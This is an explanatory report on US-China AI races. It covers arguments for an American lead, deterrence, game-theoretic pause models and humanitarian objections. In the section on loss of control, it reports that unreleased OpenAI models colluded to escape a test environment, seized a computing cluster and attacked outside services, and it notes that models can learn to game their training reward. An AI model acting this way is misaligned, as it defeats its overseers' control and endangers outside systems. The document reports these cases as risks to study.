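# International AI races: the case for restraint, proposed agreements, and what would lead great powers to accept them

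## What an AI race is and what restraint would mean

An AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up AI development mainly because it fears the other will get there first. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China. American politicians of both parties talk in these terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". It is less clear what the two countries would be racing towards, and how bad it would be to come second.

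### The technology and the two states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Much of the literature focuses on a later stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues write that it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. The Trump administration has made the term less clear by using "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including chatbots. In September 2026 the White House said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

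Compute means either the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, or the number of operations the chips perform. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a pause between two rival states, the economist Li Gan distinguishes three ways an AI company uses compute: serving customers, training stronger models, and studying how to make models safer. Using more chips for one leaves fewer for the others. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and is now equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip. One Taiwanese company makes most of the chips inside AI data centres.

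The United States and China hold most of this hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the combined performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, using data that run to August 2026, finds that the two countries also account for nearly all the compute that went into training frontier models.

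The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in hardware, and reports disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, described Chinese companies catching up in September by using their chips more efficiently, although US federal agencies accused six of them of training on American models. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, partly because of American controls on chip exports. Either way, the gap is a matter of months. An agreement between the two countries alone would cover almost all frontier development, and one that excluded either country would leave a serious competitor free to continue.

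### Three kinds of competition

AI companies would compete for customers and investors even if China had no AI industry. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a sceptical view that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States, and that talk of a contest with China began as a fiction and now serves to excuse policies those companies want. This is a fair objection to the claim that Washington and Beijing are already racing. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But talk of a race can start a real one. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built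 the atomic bomb during the Second World War. If Congress funded such a programme, Chinese planners would have to respond, even if the original case for it was false.

A military arms race in AI concerns narrower systems, such as autonomous drones, tools for cyberattack, and software that speeds up decisions in a crisis. The advantages these systems bring are mostly incremental, and a rival can match them. The main difference from older arms races is that software is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues consider this disagreement dangerous in itself, since both governments could enter a war expecting to win.

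A race to superintelligence would have a different prize, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions for the first superintelligence to provide such an advantage militarily. First, AI capability would have to jump suddenly. If it rose gradually, other states could keep pace with their own projects, or see the danger early and intervene. Second, the jump would have to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear weapons, because a state that can still retaliate against American cities can refuse American demands. Both conditions are open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and missiles even against a superintelligent opponent.

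Whether "race" is the right word depends largely on these conditions. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* points out that AI development lacks the finishing lines the space race had, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon, because each system builds on the last and nobody agrees on what would count as AGI. If progress stays like that, a state that trails by six months loses some business and prestige, but if superintelligence confers a decisive advantage, that state could lose its independence. A government can also want a general technological lead without wanting to build superintelligence first, and Katzke and Futerman took that to be the dominant position in American politics when they wrote.

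### What restraint can mean

The standard account of how enemies restrain themselves dates from the Cold War. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin treated arms control as cooperation between potential enemies, whose military relation is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), calls their definition the most widely used. It rests on interests that two hostile states share: avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. It doesn't require the states to be friends or even to reduce their weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article, says it is not clear that the level of armament must fall.

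Applied to AI, the definition covers a wide range of measures, the mildest of which do not limit development. Two governments can open a channel for handling accidents and other incidents, as Trump and Xi agreed to do in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They can also restrict what AI is used for. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Governments can also adopt common safety standards, which may delay a particular system without slowing the whole field.

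Limits on training go further. Gan compares several rules that would slow a country's AI companies without stopping them:

- A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the estimated chance of catastrophe in any month below a set level.
- A safety floor moves compute from customers to safety research.
- A model lag makes researchers work with a model some months older than the best one, which weakens the loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

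Gan studies these as rules that one government imposes at home, but two governments could write the same rules into an agreement.

A pause freezes capability for an agreed period. In the version Gan analyses, both states stop research on stronger models and continue safety research, while their stock of chips keeps growing. Those idle chips make it easier to stage a breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. Proposals for a pause therefore depend on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, such as by counting chips and auditing data centres. They also depend on the response window, the time a state has to detect and answer a breakout before it loses its position. The most demanding proposal that Katzke and Futerman mention is a global moratorium, under which everyone would stop developing superintelligence.

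A state can do some of this alone, but it then accepts the disadvantages and risks regardless of what its rival decides. Most of the argument is therefore about restraint by both states.

### Why both sides may race when both would rather not

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described the basic problem, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, so Germany had reason to build one too, and the British could see the German fleet only as a threat.

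Chip policy follows a similar pattern, in which each government can describe its actions as self-protection while giving the other a reason to keep competing. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own.

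Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows how such reasoning can go wrong. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built one, and would be much worse off if Russia alone did. If both built, both would have wasted a good deal of money, but Britain would be no worse off than before. On this reasoning, Britain should build. Jervis points out that the author never considered a fourth possibility, that neither side would build.

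In game theory, the analyst has to fill in all four boxes. The table below uses the illustrative payoffs from Gan, where one state leads in AI and the other follows. Each box lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second, and a higher number means a better outcome for that state.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

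If the follower pauses, the leader gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by advancing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. The leader therefore does better by advancing in either case. The follower faces the same payoffs, so it advances too, and each gets 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 each by pausing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, yet each does better by racing whatever the other does. A promise to pause does not help by itself, because each state would gain 0.7 by breaking it if the other kept it.

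Gan derives these numbers, which nobody has measured, from assumed values for national survival and control and from assumed risks and costs. Gan uses them to show that monitoring can sustain a pause for a limited time. The conclusion that both states race depends only on the order of the four payoffs. Their sizes matter for how much each state would spend on inspections, since neither would spend more than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause.

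The order of these payoffs is disputed. Suppose advancing alone is worth 2.0 instead of 3.2, because the winner might lose control of its own superintelligence or provoke a war. A state then prefers to pause if it expects its rival to pause, since 2.5 is more than 2.0, but it still prefers to advance if it expects its rival to advance. This is a trust dilemma, which Jervis calls the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit.

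In a trust dilemma both pausing and racing can be stable, and the outcome depends on how confident each state is that the other will pause. With 2.0 in place of 3.2, pausing is the better bet for a state that puts that chance above about 44%. Katzke and Futerman, who think a race to superintelligence has this form, give an example with a much larger reward for cooperating: 10 each if both hold back, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 each if both race, and nothing for a state that holds back alone. With those payoffs, pausing is the better bet if the chance is above about 11%. Which game two rivals are in therefore depends on how the payoff when both hold back, the box missing from the railway memorandum, compares with the payoff for building alone.

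Jervis notes that racing is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma if the two sides play only once. If they play repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on the other's, and cooperation becomes possible. Arms control between nuclear powers had many rounds, but an AI race that ended in a decisive strategic advantage might have no second round, so the comparison with past treaties is less reassuring than it first seems.

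The table also leaves out everyone who lives in neither country, so it suits a dominance standard better than a humanitarian one. A dominance standard judges a race by whether one's own state ends up ahead, while a humanitarian standard judges it by the expected effects on all people. Some writers want the leading democracy to win the race, and others want to judge it by its effects on people everywhere. Proposals to restrain or replace the race rely on mutual threats, on agreed limits or a halt, or on building or sharing advanced AI together. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether restraint serves each state's own interest, whether anyone could detect cheating, and what to learn from the limits that rival powers have accepted before and the little that Washington and Beijing have accepted so far.

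## The view that the leading democracy should win the race

Some American officials and AI executives believe the United States and its allies should build superintelligence before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much-discussed case for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

### The argument

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists, working day and night, who could make a century of progress in weapons in less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much better technology can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to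 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. In his scenario, better sensors would find submarines, drones the size of mice would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile the enemy had left.

Proponents of this view argue that if the United States held back, China would go ahead, and that a treaty would not help because the temptation to break it would be too great. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A ban on superintelligence would be closer to a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first state to cheat could threaten everyone else.

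An authoritarian winner could also make its rule permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Robots loyal to one leader would remove that check, and AI could assess every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner argues that nobody knows what the right values are, so power should stay with political systems that can notice and correct their mistakes. This argument does not depend on American values being better.

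The last step in the argument is that a longer lead leaves more room for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, or move much of its compute to research on keeping the systems under control. A country two months ahead could do neither without risking its lead. Once an American victory was clear, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and promise not to interfere in its affairs, if China accepted limits on the technology's spread.

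In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar plan, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and it would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the stronger position.

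Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Dubach's retrospective, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to tighten security as AI improved, but it loosened export controls instead. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* restated the case in January 2026, with much more about how democracies might abuse AI. It calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", although Amodei has since backed efforts to manage its pace.

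### Two reasons for wanting to win

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's aim of "global AI dominance", its promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and Trump's summary, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This version of the view treats being ahead as the goal, which is the plainest form of the dominance standard.

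Amodei wants democracies to win because of what would happen to people if they lost. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules for AI. A humanitarian standard can support this version of the view if an American victory would leave people better off.

The two versions lead to different policies on chips. The United States has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Some defenders of such sales say America wins by spreading its technology around the world. That is reasonable if winning means market share, but if the purpose of a lead is to buy time, every advanced chip sold to China shortens the lead. Amodei compares the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic (Chhabra, 2025) told a Senate committee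 that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that export controls hold back, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

James Fearon explains his doubts in detail in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer states. Superintelligence would change this only if it could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of them on the way to their targets.

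A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so even a brilliant planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could meanwhile add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or move its missile submarines into a large lake. Even a perfect missile shield would leave the defender other ways to retaliate, such as smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War is weak evidence about what a technological lead could achieve against China.

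Amodei is not sure the deterrent would hold. Powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear point when a nuclear response would make sense. Fearon concedes that something close to mind control would defeat the argument for deterrence, but he considers it fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

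Fearon is more convincing on submarines and missiles, where the countermeasures are specific and some already exist. Propaganda is harder to judge. Amodei concludes that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence, but that alone doesn't show that racing is the right precaution. A government worried about its deterrent could also spend money making its nuclear forces harder to find and destroy.

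### Who could entrench their rule

Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on AI could empower a dictator at home, because robots that obey one person would be as useful to an American president planning a coup as to a Chinese leader. Fearon similarly argues that racing to get AI with almost unlimited powers would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

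Amodei accepts much of this. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might misuse AI to seize power, competitive democracies second and AI companies fourth. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but those safeguards rely partly on the need for many people to cooperate, and AI tools need very few people to operate them. Amodei would let democracies use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

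A country with courts and elections seems less likely to end up with a permanent dictator than one without them, so who wins the race could matter a great deal. But racing may weaken that advantage. Rendall and colleagues expect it to increase secrecy and make public debate harder, and voters and legislators cannot easily check a programme they know little about.

It is also unclear how much an American victory would help people in China. Amodei writes that AI-enabled repression may be the default outcome there, and that several powers could each repress their own people even if none could defeat the others. Under Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. The Chinese government could then use AI at home in just the way Aschenbrenner fears, with the United States supplying some of the benefits of superintelligence. Amodei's coalition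 would promote democracy abroad, which offers more to Chinese citizens but gives the Chinese government more reason to resist.

### Whether a lead can buy safety

In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, published a defence of extending the US lead. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, which gives American models a lead of about eight months. Stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment could raise the compute ratio well above 100 and add several months to the lead. Chinese companies also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and preventing it could add about seven months, according to a US industry estimate. The institute thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. To reach two years, the stricter controls would have to add at least nine months to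 the current eight and the seven from preventing distillation.

The present lead of eight months is well short of what Aschenbrenner had in mind. A six-month delay, the example he gives, would cut it to two months, which he describes as no margin at all.

Espionage could remove the lead. A trained model is a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. According to the Institute for Progress, American companies cannot currently stop well-resourced state-backed groups from stealing weights. A thief would gain most from a model that could automate AI research, since it could help build its successors. Aschenbrenner gave the same warning in 2024 and put securing the AI labs ahead of every other task. The research organisation RAND has estimated that a small secure data centre would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million.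 That is cheap by the standards of frontier AI, so better protection looks achievable. But a strategy that depends on keeping a lead needs that protection in place before the critical models exist.

Even a secure lead doesn't improve safety if the leader keeps racing. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would care about a safety regime, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Amodei's experience supports their objection. He reports that American policymakers have largely rejected the chip controls and moderate regulation Anthropic has pushed for, partly because there is so much money to be made.

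The eight-month lead is over Chinese companies, so an American company that slows down alone may first lose its place to another American company. Using the lead to slow down therefore requires a rule that binds all American companies, and Amodei proposes a common legal framework. The Institute for Progress would set thresholds in advance for how dangerous automated AI research has become. When the research crossed one, companies would have an incentive to move compute and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing models.

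The American government has shown some willingness to hold a model back by restricting deployment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities were a large advance on earlier models. Such a delay gives defenders time to repair software before Chinese organisations have a similar model, which the institute expected by the end of 2026. The company can still train its next model during the delay.

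### The three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks that a race would create or increase. The simplest is that another state could overtake the United States. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. A state that ignores safety may also move faster than one that attends to it.

A race could also lead to war. Governments under pressure might hand more military decisions to AI, possibly including nuclear ones, and would have less time to think in a crisis. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Taiwan is an obvious place for a conflict to begin because of its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but they think the danger would grow if one side's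 AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

The case for racing and the risk of a preventive war also depend on whether Fearon is right about deterrence. If superintelligence cannot overcome nuclear weapons, the United States has less reason to race and China has less reason to attack. If it can, the United States has more to gain from winning, but China has more reason to start a preventive war. Governments' beliefs may matter as much as the facts. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a government could attack because it wrongly expected a rival to gain the ability to disarm it.

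Sarah Kreps, also in that collection, argues that a faster race could be safer. She says the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, and that an open, rapid race would shorten that period. Her argument depends on the race being open. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and a government that fears theft or sabotage has good reason to hide its progress.

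The third risk is losing control of the AI. Developers train models by rewarding good results, but a model can learn to get the reward in ways they did not intend. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour during training. This difficulty is called the alignment problem. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters, and attacked outside services. Those models were far from superintelligent. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

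A race leaves less time to solve the problem, draws money and people away from safety research, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. The consequences would be the same whichever country built the system, so this risk counts against racing even for someone who cares only about American power. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark therefore argues that the entente strategy is against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

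### If China races anyway

Supporters of racing can accept all three risks and still argue that American restraint would not remove them. If China built superintelligence alone, it could lose control of the system just as easily, and the United States would have given up its influence over the outcome. The case for winning is therefore strongest if the United States cannot change what China does.

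Amodei's own proposals suggest that Washington has some influence. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the recipe for powerful AI as so simple that its creation was probably inevitable, but also describes chips as a bottleneck that could slow autocracies for several years. If chips are that scarce and important, countries might also be able to count and limit them under an agreement. Export controls, however, have the advantage of not needing China's consent.

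The Institute for Progress recommends extending the American lead, developing verification technology, and using talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid advances in AI. It expects a longer lead to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. That may be true at first, but the closer the United States came to a decisive advantage, the more China would have to lose by waiting. Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate once it knows it has lost, and would offer it a deal partly to prevent a final attack on American AI projects, but China might attack before the offer came.

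## The view that the race should be judged by its effects on all people

The case for an American victory, and most of the objections to it, concern the United States and China. About 6.5 billion people, nearly four-fifths of the world's population, live in other countries. A humanitarian standard gives them the same weight as Americans and Chinese. The best policy on this standard is the one with the best expected effects on all people. Expected effects are calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

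In July 2026, Trump told reporters that "America's goal must be to dominate the future", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). John Palfrey, the president of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, objects that talk of an arms race shifts the question from how AI can serve humanity to who can win first.

Humanitarians also disagree among themselves. Some count only people alive today, while others include future generations. Some give extra weight to the worst-off. Some think it can be wrong to impose a risk on people even if they would probably benefit.

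### A danger to people who take no part

National borders would offer no protection from a superintelligence that had escaped its developers' control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a defence of its terms, argues that anyone who builds a superintelligence too early threatens everyone. Americans and Chinese would at least share in a victory if their own side won. People in Peru or Bangladesh would face the same chance of dying in a catastrophe, but they would have no share in control and might not benefit. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. The people who make the decision do not bear all of the harm, so they tend to take too much risk.

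*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), asks how much risk would be acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström doesn't base the argument on this calculation, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to absurd conclusions. But the probabilities AI developers give are far from tiny. According to Häggström, Amodei put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10–25% in 2023.

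The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% chance of extinction is the most worth accepting in return for AI's potential benefits. Häggström points out that this limit gives little protection if it applies separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A race makes this worse, because several companies release models as fast as they can and nobody is responsible for the total risk.

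### Consent

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous model might endanger.

Medicine requires informed consent in such cases, but that rule is hard to apply to a whole planet. If every person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, but with anything less, some people would bear the risk without agreeing to it. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

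No institution could hold such a vote. An American election can authorise risks to Americans but not to Indians or Brazilians, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Opinion polls are a poor substitute, but they suggest that consent is missing even in the United States, the leading country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That poll was run by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but a separate Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result.

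Someone who dies of cancer during a pause never consented to the pause either. But most people think that putting someone in danger is worse than failing to rescue them. The argument from consent depends on that distinction, which a calculation of expected effects leaves out. So a race could have good expected effects and still wrong the people it endangered.

The United States took a gamble of this kind in July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb without consulting the rest of the world. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and had concluded that it almost certainly would not. Häggström notes that in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work on the question "highly desirable".

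### Power and survival

Relative power is largely zero-sum. If the United States gains influence over China, China loses influence over the United States. Survival is different, because both countries can keep it or both can lose it. A humanitarian standard adds the two states' payoffs together, so shifts in relative power largely cancel out, while threats to each country's survival add up.

Adding the two payoffs in each box of Gan's table gives 5.0 if both pause (2.5 each), 3.8 if one races alone (3.2 and 0.6) and 2.0 if both race (1.0 each).

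The totals fall because racing adds danger and cost without adding any control. Gan gives each state a value of 1 for surviving and a value of 4 for full control, which the two states must divide. Together they have 6 in any future without a catastrophe, whoever is in control. Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. The expected values are 0.9 × 6, 0.8 × 6 and 0.6 × 6, and subtracting the costs of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 leaves 5.0, 3.8 and 2.0.

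A government that considers only its own payoff judges the race differently. If its rival pauses, it gains 0.7 by racing, while the rival loses 1.9 and everyone else faces another ten percentage points of catastrophic risk. If the catastrophe meant extinction, that added risk would amount to an expected 650 million deaths outside the two countries.

Officials might accept this trade. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. It compares this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking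 a nuclear war.

A person can sincerely prefer death to foreign rule, and a humanitarian has no reason to dismiss that preference. But an official who acts on it also risks the lives of fellow citizens who would rather live, and of billions of people whom neither side was threatening to conquer. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls great-power competition "suicidally reckless" if AI is as dangerous as its makers say.

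### The campaign to ban nuclear weapons

The closest precedent is the humanitarian initiative on nuclear weapons. Governments had long discussed these weapons mainly in terms of deterrence and the balance between arsenals. From about 2010, a group of states without nuclear weapons tried to turn the discussion to what the weapons do to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the effects of a nuclear explosion. The Norwegian conference concluded that probably no state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency. The conferences also considered how smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and cause famine in countries that had taken no part in the war. Attendance had grown to 158 states by the last conference, in Vienna.

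States without nuclear weapons argued that they had a right to a say over them because they too would suffer in a nuclear war. In July 2017, 122 of these states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

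None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined it. The United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. They argued that the treaty was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which in their view had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less legitimate, as an earlier ban did for landmines.

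The initiative showed that most of the world's governments can turn a humanitarian argument into law, but that the law can do little without the states that have the weapons. An AI treaty that the United States and China refused to join would leave out nearly all frontier development. Some smaller states have more leverage over AI than they had over nuclear weapons, since Taiwan makes most of the chips and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. But both Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for their security.

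Campaigners have begun to link AI with nuclear weapons. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) recalls that the world missed a chance to avoid living in permanent fear when nuclear weapons were first being developed. More than 200 academics, innovators and Nobel laureates signed the declaration, which calls for responsible AI development and the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, according to Interaksyon's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration*. The declaration's treaty proposal is narrower and would not restrict the race to superintelligence. The signatories want to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations, Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

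### Whether everyone has a stake in who wins

Adding up payoffs treats control by either state as equally good for the world. Supporters of a democratic victory would reject that assumption. If one state would govern a world with superintelligence much better than the other, people everywhere have a stake in which one wins, and a humanitarian should take that into account.

The following calculation is this report's own and uses Gan's numbers. Let V be how much better the world would be if the better state had full control rather than none. Half the control adds half of V, and this gain counts only if there is no catastrophe. For example, if both states pause, the better state has half the control and the world survives with probability 0.9, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.9 × V = 0.45V.

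| Outcome | Total without V | Total with V |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5.0 | 5.0 + 0.45V |
| Better state races alone | 3.8 | 3.8 + 0.8V |
| Worse state races alone | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Both race | 2.0 | 2.0 + 0.3V |

A lone race by the better state beats a mutual pause only if V is greater than about 3.4. A world without a catastrophe is worth 6 if the worse state has full control, so the world would have to be more than 50% better under the better state. That is a large difference, but someone who expects the worse state to impose a permanent global tyranny could reasonably think the real difference is larger, so the objection can succeed on these numbers.

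But the result depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. If the chance of catastrophe in a lone race were 30% instead of 20%, V would have to exceed 7.2. At 55% or more, no value of V would be enough, because full control with at most a 45% chance of survival adds no more value than half the control with a 90% chance.

A bigger difficulty is that a government that chooses to race can't control whether its rival races too. If there is a 25% chance that the rival races, V has to exceed 7.3 to justify racing. If the chance is 50%, V has to exceed 21, and from 70% upwards no value of V is high enough. A race between both states is never better than a pause by both, because the better state gets the same half share of control but is less likely to survive to use it.

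Supporters of racing may answer that the rival is already racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* cites the example of the American Enterprise Institute, which pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence and argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. When the worse state is certain to race, the total is 2.0 + 0.3V if the better state also races and 3.8 if it holds back. Joining the race is therefore better for the world only if V exceeds 6.

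Few governments would hold back on those terms, and they could dispute an assumption behind the figure. In Gan's example, a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. If a careful second racer raised it only to 25%, joining would be better for the world once V exceeded 2.4. The effect of joining on the world therefore depends largely on whether the second racer adds a large risk of its own or brings safer methods that the first would adopt.

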